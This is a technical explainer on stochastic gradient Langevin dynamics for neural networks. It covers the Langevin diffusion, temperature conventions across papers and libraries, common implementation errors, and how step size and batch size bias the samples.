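# Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics in neural network training: noise, exploration and sampling

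## From gradient descent to sampling with noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm for adjusting the parameters of a statistical model, often the weights of a neural network. Each step moves the weights slightly down the slope of the training error, estimated from a small batch of data, and then adds Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and the weights head towards one good setting. If the noise is the right size and the steps are small enough, the weights keep moving, and the share of time they spend in each region approaches a known probability distribution. Welling and Teh (2011) named the method in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, though its parts are older.

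### Descent, and two reasons to disturb it

Write the d weights of a network as one vector w, and suppose the training set holds N examples. For each example a loss function turns the network's error into a number. The average of these numbers is the mean training loss L(w). Its gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent goes the other way:

w ← w − η·∇L(w)

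The step size η sets how far the parameters move in each update. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all N examples, which is a lot of computation for one small step. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a mini-batch of b examples at random and uses their average gradient. This estimate is correct on average, but each step has some error, called mini-batch noise, whose variance falls roughly as 1/b.

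Gradient descent stalls wherever the gradient is zero. This happens at the global minimum, where the loss is lowest, but also at local minima, where every small move raises the loss although lower points exist elsewhere, and at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A small push is enough to leave a saddle point, but leaving a local minimum requires moving uphill, which gradient descent with small steps and exact gradients never does. One reason to add noise deliberately is to escape saddle points and local minima.

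The other reason comes from Bayesian statistics. Many weight settings may fit the training data about equally well but disagree about new inputs, so picking one hides the uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights that expresses what seems plausible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability each setting assigns to the data. The product, rescaled so that the total probability is one, is the posterior. If the loss is the negative log probability of an example, and L also includes the prior's negative log density divided by N, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−N·L(w)). With N = 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.001 in L cuts the density by a factor of e^50.

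*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make predictions with such a distribution. The probability of a future observation is an average over the posterior, which one can estimate by drawing n weight settings and averaging their predictions. The error shrinks as 1/sqrt(n) if the draws are independent, but drawing from the posterior is difficult.

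### The Langevin diffusion

Langevin dynamics began as a physical model of a particle that a surrounding fluid jostles at random. The version that matters here has no momentum. The weights slide down the loss surface in continuous time while Brownian motion B, the limit of very many tiny independent kicks, shakes them:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + sqrt(2T) dB

The temperature T sets the strength of the noise. In the long run, this process, the Langevin diffusion, visits weights with density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), which is the Gibbs distribution. Setting T = 1/N gives the posterior.

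To see why, picture a huge cloud of independent copies of the process, with density p(w) at the point w. The slope carries copies downhill, a flow of −p∇L. The shaking carries them from crowded places to emptier ones, a flow of −T∇p. The density at a point changes only if more copies flow in than out:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L + T∇p)

For p proportional to exp(−L/T), the gradient ∇p equals −p∇L/T, and the bracket is zero everywhere. Downhill drift and outward spreading cancel at every point, so the cloud keeps its shape. The equation is known as the Fokker–Planck equation, and Kronfeld (1992), in *Dynamics of Langevin Simulations*, derives it for quantum field simulations by taking the small-step limit of the computer update. Fearnhead and colleagues give a different proof that the target density is preserved. They show that if the starting point already follows this density, the expected value of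 every suitably smooth test function has zero rate of change. They also stress that the process needs only the gradient of the log density, so there is no need to compute the constant that makes the density integrate to one, which requires a usually infeasible integral over all d weights.

That result depends heavily on the condition "in the long run". *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory of how copying components emerge in attention networks, takes time to infinity first and then the noise to zero. Ordinary training has no injected noise from the start, so it can get stuck in a local minimum that a noisy process would eventually leave. The theory still matched training with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, but the match relied on discarding the stuck runs.

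### The update a computer can run

A computer has to take finite steps. Replacing the exact gradient with a mini-batch gradient g, and the Brownian motion with a fresh standard Gaussian vector ξ at each step, gives SGLD:

w ← w − η·g + sqrt(2ηT)·ξ

The middle term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the last term is the injected noise. The noise term has a square root because the variances of independent noise draws add up. Each draw has variance 2ηT in every coordinate, and one unit of time takes 1/η steps, so the total variance per coordinate is 2T whatever the step size.

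A one-dimensional bowl shows what finite steps cost. Let L = ½hw², where h is the curvature. The Gibbs distribution is then a Gaussian with variance T/h. With an exact gradient, each update multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and adds noise of variance 2ηT, so the variance settles where these balance, at

T / (h·(1 − ηh/2))

At ηh = 0.1, the sampled distribution has about 5% too much variance. At ηh = 1 it has twice the correct variance, and from ηh = 2 upwards the iterates diverge. Kronfeld derives the first-order error for a general function in the exponent, and his formula agrees with this one in the quadratic case. For less regular targets, *Log-concave sampling* (Dwivedi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1996 result of Roberts and Tweedie that a poorly chosen step size can leave the chain with no long-run distribution, even when the continuous process is well behaved.

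The standard way to remove this bias is the Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each proposed move with a probability chosen so that the chain's stationary distribution is exactly the target. The test requires the target density at the old and new weights, and computing it takes a pass over all the data. SGLD skips the test, so its samples have some bias.

Mini-batches add a further error. If single-example gradients have variance C, mini-batch noise adds about η²C/b to the variance of each step. In the bowl with constant C, this has the same effect as raising the temperature from T to T + ηC/(2b). For the general case, Fearnhead and colleagues say more loosely that SGLD targets something close to a tempered version of the posterior. Because the variance from mini-batch noise is proportional to η² and the variance from injected noise is proportional to η, the injected noise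 dominates when steps are small.

### From physics to mini-batches

The sampler with exact gradients came from physics. Dwivedi and colleagues trace it back at least to Parisi, who used it to compute correlations in 1981. That same year, Parisi and Wu introduced the Langevin approach to field theory in a separate paper, which Di Renzo, Marchesini and colleagues credit with starting the approach's extensive use in Monte Carlo simulation.

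Optimisation theorists arrived at nearly the same formula with another aim, to find a global minimum using noise that fades away. In *Recursive stochastic algorithms for global optimization in IRd*, Gelfand and Mitter (1990; journal version 1991) studied gradient descent with imprecise gradients, adding Gaussian noise to keep the search out of strictly local minima. *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd* (Gelfand and Mitter, 1990) restates the main theorem. If the loss and the gradient errors are well enough behaved, the iterates do not drift off to infinity, and the temperature falls slowly enough (like 1/log log k after k steps), then the probability of being more than any fixed distance from the set of global minima goes to zero.

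Welling and Teh kept the injected noise at the strength the posterior requires and let only the steps shrink. They complained that Bayesian methods had not benefited from large datasets because typical samplers went through all the data at every iteration. They proposed taking the mini-batch gradient, adding the Langevin noise and dropping the accept-reject test.

### One update, two phases

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics was attractive because it moves from optimization to sampling without a change of algorithm. Early in training, when the steps are large, mini-batch noise is much larger than the injected noise, and the method behaves like stochastic gradient descent. As the steps shrink, the injected noise becomes the larger of the two, and the method draws samples from the posterior.

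Welling and Teh's argument assumes that the step sizes sum to infinity, so that the chain can travel any distance, while their squares have a finite sum. Late in the run, the weights barely move over a stretch of steps whose sizes sum to a small fixed amount. The gradient steps therefore add up to roughly one exact gradient step of that total size, and the injected noise adds up to the noise of one Langevin step of the same size. The mini-batch errors are nearly independent, so their variances also add, but each variance is proportional to a squared step size, and their sum tends to zero as the steps shrink. The whole stretch therefore approximates an ordinary Langevin step with the full gradient.

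Welling and Teh called their argument intuitive and left a solid proof of convergence to future work. Teh and others published proofs for decaying steps in 2016, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cautions that the assumptions typically fail for the neural networks it considers. Welling and Teh also acknowledged that the chain moves more and more slowly as the steps shrink. They suggested holding the step size constant once it is small enough, and Fearnhead and colleagues report that decaying schedules are uncommon in practice.

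Welling and Teh's first demonstration had two parameters. They drew 100 data points from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, both with variance 2, one centred at θ1 and the other at θ1 + θ2. The true values were θ1 = 0 and θ2 = 1, and the priors were Gaussians with mean zero and variances 10 and 1. Setting θ1 = 1 and θ2 = −1 gives the same two centres in swapped order, so the posterior has a second peak there. The run used a batch size of 1 and 10,000 sweeps through the data, a million updates in all, while the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. In the notation used here, η fell from 0.5 to 0.005 at T = 1/100, because their step size multiplies half the gradient of the summed log posterior.

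The paper called the estimated posterior "very accurate" compared with the true one. A plot of the noise variances showed both phases, with mini-batch noise larger at first and injected noise larger later. In a second run, as the step size shrank from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸, the rate at which an accept-reject test would have rejected moves fell towards zero, which supports leaving the test out.

This shows that the mechanism works on a very easy problem, with far more updates per parameter than a neural network gets: a million for two parameters. The paper's other models were logistic regression and independent component analysis, a method for unmixing signals. On ten channels of brain recordings, SGLD produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while a Langevin sampler with the accept-reject test took 9,000 seconds to produce 100,000, and the plotted distributions looked very similar. But in the corresponding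 experiment on artificial signals, Welling and Teh started the accept-reject sampler from SGLD's last estimate to put both in the same local maximum. That comparison tests how well SGLD samples a region it has already found, and gives much less evidence about whether it would find the others.

### Four jobs for one algorithm

People now use SGLD for different purposes, and a good result for one purpose can be irrelevant or even a bad sign for another.

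The aim inherited from Gelfand and Mitter is to lower the training loss. For this, the chain only has to pass through a good region once, and its samples don't need to follow the right distribution. Correct sampling even works against this aim. If the loss is quadratic and curves upward in all d directions, weights drawn from the Gibbs distribution at temperature T have an average loss dT/2 above the minimum, so a perfect sampler at a fixed temperature does worse on the training set than plain gradient descent, which reaches the minimum.

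Welling and Teh promised "in-built protection against overfitting", by which they meant a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between loss on new data and loss on the training data. They argued that one should not optimise beyond the scale of the posterior, since the data do not support any finer precision. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments did not include a comparison with the same training without the injected noise. A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean better predictions, because noise can shrink the gap by raising the training loss while leaving the loss on new data unchanged.

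When predictions are averaged over many sampled networks, the networks need to differ in ways that affect predictions on new inputs. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (2026) uses SGLD for this purpose, sampling from the posterior of a network that learns from several teacher networks. Fearnhead and colleagues note that on challenging problems researchers have judged SGLD by its accuracy on held-out data rather than by how closely the samples match the posterior. Averaging over networks near one good solution may be enough to raise that accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that the samples match the posterior.

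SGLD can also be used to measure the loss surface near a trained network's weights w0, where sampling accurately around w0 matters more than finding a lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses SGLD this way, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, treat local posterior sampling as a task with its own benchmark. The average loss of nearby samples depends on the shape of the surface. A direction in which the loss grows as the square of the distance adds T/2 to the average, while a flatter one in which it grows as the fourth power adds only T/4. Because the measurement is an average over the sampled distribution, errors in that distribution directly affect the result. If the chain moves to a lower minimum, which would be useful in training, the measurement no longer describes w0.

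## Setting the amount of noise

Whether SGLD samples from the posterior, explores widely or behaves like ordinary training depends on the temperature T. Many programs have no setting for T as defined here, and the learning rate, noise level and loss function together determine it. Papers and software libraries define these quantities differently, so the same numbers in two programs can give temperatures that differ by a factor of N.

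### Reading the temperature off the update

An update without momentum or per-weight rescaling comes down to two numbers. One is the factor η that ends up multiplying the gradient of the mean training loss. The other is the standard deviation s of the noise that each weight receives in one step. SGLD has s² = 2ηT, so

T = s² / (2η)

One can find s in unfamiliar code by running steps with the gradient set to zero. One can find η by switching the noise off and dividing the change in a weight by the gradient of the mean loss with respect to that weight.

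Welling and Teh work with the summed log posterior, whose gradient is −N∇L. Their step multiplies this gradient by ε/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so ε = 2η/N and T = ε/(2η) = 1/N. Their form has no temperature setting because it always targets the posterior. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier (2017), in *Natural Langevin Dynamics for Neural Networks*, make the same conversion to compare step sizes directly with those of stochastic gradient descent. With N = 50,000, an ordinary learning rate of 0.1 becomes ε = 0.000004, which is far smaller than the learning rates normally used to train networks.

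Papers on optimisation usually keep the mean loss and write the noise as sqrt(2η/β)·ξ, where β = 1/T is the inverse temperature. The posterior corresponds to β = N. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) uses this form, as does *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ge, Huang and Wu, 2026), which writes the inverse temperature as γ.

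A third method is to add noise of variance σ² to the gradient and then take an ordinary step. The step multiplies the noise by η, so s = ησ and T = ησ²/2. If σ is constant, decaying the learning rate therefore also lowers the temperature, whether or not this is intended. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, used the same σ² at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, so the temperature differed tenfold between the two settings. Holding T fixed requires σ² = 2T/η, which means adding more gradient noise at smaller learning rates.

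| Form of the update | Factor on ∇L | Noise variance per weight | Temperature T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log posterior, step ε | εN/2 | ε | 1/N |
| Mean loss, inverse temperature β | η | 2η/β | 1/β |
| Noise of variance σ² added to the gradient | η | η²σ² | ησ²/2 |

Many Bayesian papers measure temperature relative to the posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020), for example, T = 1 corresponds to the posterior itself. Dividing that paper's temperatures by N converts them to the scale used here.

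### Why noise scales with the square root of the step size

When the step size η is reduced, the gradient step shrinks in proportion to η, but the noise should shrink only in proportion to sqrt(η). For example, if η is halved and the number of steps doubled, two new gradient steps add up to about one old step wherever the gradient hardly changes. The variances of independent noise draws add, so to keep the total noise the same, each draw must have half the old variance, or about 0.71 times the old standard deviation.

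For a weight with gradient g, the ratio of noise to gradient step is sqrt(2T/η)/|g|, which grows without limit as η goes to zero. Cutting η by a factor of 100 makes each gradient step 100 times smaller but each noise draw only ten times smaller. The noise in a single step is then ten times larger relative to the gradient step, but the process as a whole has not changed.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has N = 50,000 training images. At the posterior temperature, T = 1/N = 0.00002. With η = 0.1, the noise per weight per step is

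sqrt(2 × 0.1 × 0.00002) = 0.002

In a layer where each unit has 400 inputs, a common initialisation gives the weights a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(400) = 0.05.

But the squared length of the noise vector is a sum over all the network's weights, so with d weights its length is very close to 0.002·sqrt(d), or 6.3 for d = 10 million. If the gradient has norm 1, the gradient step has length 0.1, and the noise is about 63 times longer. One might expect noise this large to wipe out whatever the network learns.

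Comparing lengths is misleading here, because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the gradient. Along the gradient itself, the noise moves the weights by about 0.002 per step, a fiftieth of the gradient step. The gap widens with more steps. After 100 steps with a steady gradient, the gradient has moved the weights 10 units, while the noise has moved them about 0.02 in that direction. Over k steps, the total length of the noise grows as 6.3·sqrt(k) and the gradient's contribution as 0.1k, so the two are equal after about 4,000 steps if the gradient keeps its direction for that long.

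Noise raises the loss through curvature. Adding noise of variance s² in every direction raises the loss on average by ½s²·tr(H), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvature over all d directions. With s² = 2ηT, the increase is ηT·tr(H) per step, while a small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖². The loss therefore rises on average if T·tr(H) is larger than ‖∇L‖². In the example, the two effects balance when the trace is 50,000, an average curvature of only 0.005 per weight. Whether a network can tolerate noise at the posterior temperature therefore depends on its total curvature. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help once the steps are already small, because both effects are proportional to η.

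In flat directions the noise does not raise the loss at first, and the weights drift. After about 625 steps they have moved by 0.05, the size of a typical initial weight. Only the prior eventually limits this drift. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 adds a curvature of only 1/N to L, so it takes around N/η = 500,000 steps to have much effect.

### The loss at equilibrium

The average excess loss of dT/2 near a quadratic minimum, mentioned earlier, follows from a short calculation. Take axes along which the curvatures are h₁, …, h_d, all positive, and measure the weights from the minimum:

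L = L_min + ½·(h₁w₁² + … + h_d·w_d²)

Under the Gibbs distribution, the weights then vary independently along each axis, with variance T/hᵢ along axis i. That axis adds ½hᵢ × T/hᵢ = T/2 to the average loss, and all d axes together add dT/2. The weights stay closer to the minimum in steeper directions, and the curvatures cancel because the variance is inversely proportional to the curvature.

Raginsky and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order, dT times a logarithmic factor, for a draw from the Gibbs distribution. Their bound holds for smooth non-convex losses whose gradient pulls the weights inwards when they are far from the origin, and it does not require the loss to be quadratic anywhere.

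At T = 1/N the quadratic rule gives an excess of d/(2N), half the number of weights per training example, which is 100 in the worked example. L includes the prior, and the prior term can account for most of this rise. A rise of 100 in the data loss alone would make the network useless, since a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. If a direction has curvature a from the data and p from the prior, it adds T/2 to L in total, but only the share a/(a + p) of that goes to the data loss. The data loss therefore rises by roughly T/2 for each direction that the data constrain much more tightly than the prior does. In the example, 10,000 such directions out of ten million would raise it by 0.1.

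The experiments of Marceau-Caron and Ollivier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, provide a rough check of the rule. Their network had two hidden layers of 400 units and about 478,000 weights in all, so with 60,000 images dT/2 would be about 4. The training loss was 0.036 for the averaged predictions from plain SGLD, against 0.0003 for stochastic gradient descent. Noise at the posterior temperature therefore raised the training loss a great deal, but only to about a hundredth of what the rule gives for L. Some of the gap arises because averaging predictions lowers the loss and because part of dT/2 goes to the prior term. The chain had also probably not reached equilibrium, since the step size halved every 10,000 updates. Starting from a minimum, the loss rises towards dT/2 very slowly in flat directions, so a loss well under dT/2 may only mean that the run was short.

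The temperature can also be checked without knowing where the minimum is, by measuring w·∇L/d, which physicists call the configurational temperature. Integration by parts shows that its average under the Gibbs distribution is T, for any loss that grows fast enough at large weights. Wenzel and colleagues measured it on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They used a sampler with momentum and compared versions with and without two precautions, rescaling the weights layer by layer and repeatedly shrinking the step size to zero. With both precautions, the measured temperature was 0.94 times the target and the accuracy was 88.2%. With neither, the temperature was 1.7 times the target but the accuracy was still 86.9%, so accuracy alone would hardly reveal the error in temperature.

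The check can also miss serious errors. When the sampler was run without precautions on a film review classifier, the average configurational temperature was within 2% of the target, but the classifier's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between the two classes. A separate check on the momentum of each group of weights revealed the problem, because only 38% of the readings fell inside an interval that should contain 99% of them. Plain SGLD has no momentum, so this second check can't be used with it.

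### Mistakes and how they show

The largest errors come from confusing the mean loss with the summed loss. The optimiser in Apache MXNet's *Source code for mxnet.optimizer.sgld* takes half a step along the gradient and adds noise with variance equal to the learning rate, as Welling and Teh do, but the code does not include N. Given the gradient of a mean loss, it runs at T = 1. In the worked example, the noise is then 0.45 per weight per step, 224 times the correct amount, and the loss rises sharply almost at once. If the loss is summed over the mini-batch, T = 1/b, which is still much too high and changes with the batch size.

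Other libraries allow the same mistake. TensorFlow's SGLD optimiser takes a mean loss and has a dataset-size setting that defaults to 1. Normal Computing's guide *Constructing Log Posteriors* recommends averaging the log likelihood over the batch, dividing the log prior by N and setting the temperature to 1/N, but the library's SGLD function has a default temperature of 1. Timaeus' *devinterp.optim* package, which researchers use to measure trained networks, issues a warning if the temperature is left at 1. Its "temperature" argument is also misleadingly named. The update multiplies the mean-loss gradient by an inverse temperature, and the argument's recommended value, the batch size divided by its logarithm, only makes sense as the inverse of T, so raising this "temperature" makes the sampling colder.

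Dividing by N once too often is harder to notice. In lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.sgld* (2023), the noise is a "noise factor" times sqrt(2η), so T is the square of that factor. The posterior needs a factor of 1/sqrt(N), and entering 1/N instead gives T = 1/N². Marceau-Caron and Ollivier found an error of this size in the code of a 2016 paper by Li and others, and could not reproduce the paper's good results. Wenzel and colleagues also attribute that paper's low temperature to an implementation mistake, but they put the temperature at 1/(N·sqrt(N)), which still makes the injected noise far too weak.

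At T = 1/N² the noise in the worked example is about 0.000009 per weight, and the run looks like ordinary, successful training. Setting the temperature too low by mistake is dangerous because the error can go unnoticed. Too much noise ruins a run, so people look for the cause, but too little often improves test results. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that sampled networks below the posterior temperature, and in two of them the low temperature was originally unintended.

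A missing factor of 2 changes the temperature too little to stand out in a loss curve. Normal Computing's *SGLD* cites Welling and Teh for its algorithm but takes a full step ε with noise variance 2εT, whereas Welling and Teh take half a step with variance ε. Both forms are correct, but combining the step from one with the noise from the other gives the wrong temperature. With a summed log posterior, half a step with variance 2ε gives T = 2/N instead of 1/N, and a full step with variance ε gives T = 1/(2N). A wrong factor in the loss can also hide the error. TensorFlow's documentation includes an example that samples from a three-dimensional Gaussian, but its loss lacks the usual factor of ½, so a correct sampler would produce half the intended variance. The example prints only the mean of the samples, which is right even if the variance is wrong. A better test is to run the code on L = ½‖w‖²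 with a small step and check that each weight has variance T.

In regression, the correct temperature also depends on v, the variance of the errors in the data. Squared error must be divided by 2v to give a negative log probability, so with a plain mean squared error the posterior is at T = 2v/N. If predictions typically miss by 0.1, v is 0.01, and sampling at T = 1/N uses a temperature 50 times too high. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier warn that setting v to 1 gives a poor posterior.

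Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero and acts as a Gaussian prior, whose width depends on where the code adds the pull. The lightning-uq-box optimiser adds λw to the mean-loss gradient, so the implied prior variance is T/λ. A prior of variance 1 with N = 50,000 needs λ = 0.00002, while the common training value of 0.0005 gives a variance of 0.04. Lowering T with λ fixed also narrows the prior. The Timaeus package applies weight decay outside the factor that multiplies the data gradient, so λ is one over the prior variance at any temperature. Two experiments that both halve the temperature can therefore sample from different families of distributions. A wrong prior makes the weights settle at the wrong overall size, but a short run may not show this.

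Momentum changes the temperature because the optimiser reuses each noise draw. With momentum coefficient μ, any gradient or noise added to the momentum buffer eventually moves the weights by 1/(1 − μ) times its size. The effective step size is therefore η/(1 − μ), but the noise variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − μ)². Adding noise of variance 2ηT to the buffer thus gives a temperature of T/(1 − μ), which is ten times the target at μ = 0.9. Adding the same noise directly to the weights after the momentum step gives roughly (1 − μ)T, a tenth of the target. In the notation used here, Wenzel and colleagues derive a correct buffer noise variance of 2(1 − μ)ηT. Measuring the configurational temperature can reveal an error this large.

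Adam causes a different kind of error because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient, including any added noise. When the noise dominates this average, Adam rescales the noise to a step of about η regardless of σ (ignoring Adam's momentum), so a larger σ mainly shrinks the gradient's contribution to the step. *DP-AdamBC* (2023) documents this effect in private training, where the noise hides individual examples. On a text classification task, the noise dominated the running average, and Adam behaved more like noisy stochastic gradient descent with momentum. A sign of this problem is that raising σ slows learning but barely changes the length of the updates.

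Adding equal noise to all weights after Adam has rescaled the gradient is wrong, because weights with different step sizes then have different temperatures. The noise must be rescaled along with the gradient. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier give a rule for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam. If D is the running average of a weight's squared gradient, the rule divides the gradient by D^(1/2) and the noise by D^(1/4). A weight whose typical gradient is 100 times smaller than another's therefore gets a step size 100 times larger but only ten times the noise. The rule assumes that D changes slowly.

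Data augmentation can make the right value of N unclear even when the code is correct. Wenzel and colleagues flipped their CIFAR-10 images at random and shifted them by up to four pixels each way, which gives 162 versions of each image. Together, these versions may carry more information than one observation, but less than 162 independent ones. They mention a sampling paper that counted each image about five times, which makes its temperature 1/(5N) if N is the number of original images, and other papers on a related method that used factors of 5 and 10. The usual loss averages the log probability over the versions, whereas a proper likelihood for an image of unknown version would average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm. Changing N cannot turn one into the other. Sampler diagnostics cannot determine the right N either, because a chain may sample perfectly at whatever temperature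 its user chose. Two results at "the posterior temperature" are comparable only if both papers state the N they used.

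## Choosing the step size and batch size

Finite steps and mini-batch noise both widen the sampled distribution, so the samples can have a temperature above T even when T is set correctly in the code. Reducing the step size shrinks both errors but requires more updates to cover the same distance. At ordinary training learning rates, the error from mini-batch noise is usually much larger than the error from finite steps.

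### Mini-batch noise as extra temperature

Return to the one-dimensional bowl L = ½hw², with C the variance of the single-example gradients. Each update multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and adds independent noise of variance 2ηT + η²C/b, so the variance of w settles at

V = (T + ηC/(2b)) / (h·(1 − ηh/2))

The correct variance is T/h. The factor 1 − ηh/2 comes from the finite step size, and ηC/(2b) is the extra temperature from mini-batches. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derived the same two errors for the posterior of a Gaussian mean. They also found that the samples average to the right value at any stable step size, so in this problem the error affects only their spread.

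Take N = 50,000 and T = 0.00002 as before, with C = 1 and b = 128. At η = 0.1 the extra temperature is 0.1/256, or about 0.0004, which is some 20 times T. The injected noise supplies only a twentieth of the total, and the run is mostly ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Bringing the extra down to a tenth of T requires η of about 0.0005. For a direction with h = 1, the formula gives:

| Step size η | Extra temperature ÷ T | Sampled variance ÷ correct variance | Steps to forget the start, 1/(ηh) | Passes through the data |
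|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 2.97 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 0.0005 | 0.098 | 1.10 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 0.00005 | 0.0098 | 1.01 | 20,000 | 51 |

A larger batch also helps, but it has to be very large. If no example repeats within a batch, the variance of the gradient error is C·(1/b − 1/N), which reaches zero when the batch is the whole dataset. With η = 0.1, reducing the extra temperature to a tenth of T then takes a batch of about 16,700 images, a third of the training set.

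In a network, C varies so much between directions that its average can hide harmful mini-batch noise. Suppose single-example gradients have a norm of about 10 and there are 10 million weights. The average C per weight is then only 0.00001, even if 100 directions have C = 1 and the rest have almost none. The temperature in those 100 directions would be 20 times too high, but an average over all weights, such as the configurational temperature, would rise by only 0.02%.

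The hot directions tend to be the steep ones. If L is a negative log probability and the model fits well, the variance of the single-example gradients in a direction roughly equals the curvature there, so C ≈ h. For small steps, the samples then have a variance of about T/h + η/(2b). The first term is the correct variance, which is small in steep directions and large in flat ones. The second comes from mini-batches and is the same in every direction. With η = 0.1 and b = 128, it exceeds the first wherever h is above 0.05. The samples are therefore spread more evenly across directions than the posterior is, and changing T alone cannot correct this.

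Peyré (2026) proves the equal spread for stochastic gradient descent on least squares, to first order in the step size, in *The covariance of SGD iterates*. At the next order, the random curvature of individual examples makes the spread unequal. The proof assumes that each step uses a fresh, independent example and that the linear model is correct, with constant error variance. Most training code instead shuffles the data and goes through it in order, which makes successive mini-batch errors negatively correlated. The formula for V therefore probably overstates the extra noise in directions where the weights move little during one pass.

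### The sampling threshold

Welling and Teh proposed collecting samples only once the injected noise exceeds the mini-batch noise in every direction. Their test compares the variances of the two kinds of noise in a single step:

α = (η²C/b) / (2ηT) = ηC/(2bT)

This equals the extra temperature divided by T. In their notation, the condition is ε·N²·λ/(4b) ≪ 1, where λ is the largest variance of the single-example gradients in any direction. Substituting ε = 2η/N and T = 1/N gives the formula above, with λ in place of C. The run at η = 0.1 has α = 19.5, so by this test it never starts to sample.

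Cold posteriors are harder to sample because α has T in the denominator. At a tenth of the posterior temperature, keeping α the same requires a step ten times smaller or a much larger batch.

The threshold also sets a minimum amount of computation. With C ≈ h and T = 1/N, choosing α fixes ηh at 2bα/N. The influence of the starting point then takes about N/(2bα) steps to decay in the steepest direction. Each step uses b examples, so the total is N/(2α) examples, or five passes through the data at α = 0.1. This total doesn't depend on the batch size, because halving the batch halves the computation per step but also halves the largest acceptable step size. Welling and Teh reached a similar estimate, on the order of N/b steps to cross the posterior, and conceded that their method is "not a silver bullet".

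The time a direction takes is inversely proportional to its curvature. If the steepest direction takes five passes, one with a hundredth of its curvature takes 500.

By the same relations, the relative error in the variance is about ηh/2 from discretisation and ηhN/(2b) from mini-batches. The mini-batch error is therefore N/b times larger, or 390 times in the example, so a step size that is safe with exact gradients can be far too large with mini-batches.

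### Decreasing steps or a fixed step

Welling and Teh shrink the step size during the run, which eventually removes both errors but also makes successive samples more alike. A plain average would give too much weight to the end of the run, so they weight each sample by its step size.

Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014; journal version 2016), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, worked out how fast the step size should shrink. Bias dominates the error if it shrinks too slowly, but if it shrinks too fast, the chain hardly moves and random error dominates. The best balance is a step size that falls as k^(−1/3) after k steps, which makes the error of an average over K steps fall as K^(−1/3). Cutting the error tenfold then takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many samples if they were independent. This step size shrinks more slowly than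 Welling and Teh's conditions allow, because they require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, and that needs an exponent above 1/2.

A fixed step does equally well if it suits the length of the run. Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps by a constant times

η² + 1/(Kη)

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the random error, which is larger for small steps because the chain moves less far. The best η is proportional to K^(−1/3), and the error again falls as K^(−1/3). With a fixed step, a run 1,000 times longer therefore needs a step ten times smaller. A decreasing schedule allows one to extend the run without a permanent bias.

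Vollmer and colleagues also proposed a correction that keeps the fixed step but injects less noise, to compensate for the noise from mini-batches. In the Gaussian example, it multiplies the injected noise by 1 − α/2, which lowers the excess variance from a fraction α to a fraction α²/4. At α = 0.1, the excess falls from 10% to 0.25%. But above α = 4 the correction increases the excess, and at α = 19.5 it would raise it from about 20 times the correct variance to 95 times. Their plots for 1,000 data points show the same pattern. With batches of 200, the corrected method had less bias at every step size they tried, but with batches of 10, plain SGLD was better at large steps.

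How fast the bias shrinks as η falls depends on the higher moments of the mini-batch noise as well as its variance. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, measure bias as the smallest root-mean-square distance the samples would have to move to match the target. For strongly convex losses, they prove that this distance is at most proportional to η if the noise has a finite fourth moment, and at most proportional to sqrt(η) if only its variance is known to be finite.

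Their counterexample uses gradient errors that are almost always zero but occasionally huge. The samples have the same variance as they would with Gaussian errors of equal variance, but their distribution has the wrong shape. When the huge errors occurred once in 100 million steps, the bias fell roughly as sqrt(η) over a range of step sizes, and in proportion to η at smaller step sizes. On data with rare, extreme gradients, halving the step size may therefore remove only about 30% of the bias.

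### More data at the same learning rate

Practitioners usually keep η and b about the same when they get more data. The posterior temperature 1/N then falls, but the extra temperature ηC/(2b) does not. In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) proved that, for convex losses, the posterior narrows towards a point as N grows, but the long-run distribution of SGLD keeps a fixed width and approaches that of stochastic gradient descent without injected noise.

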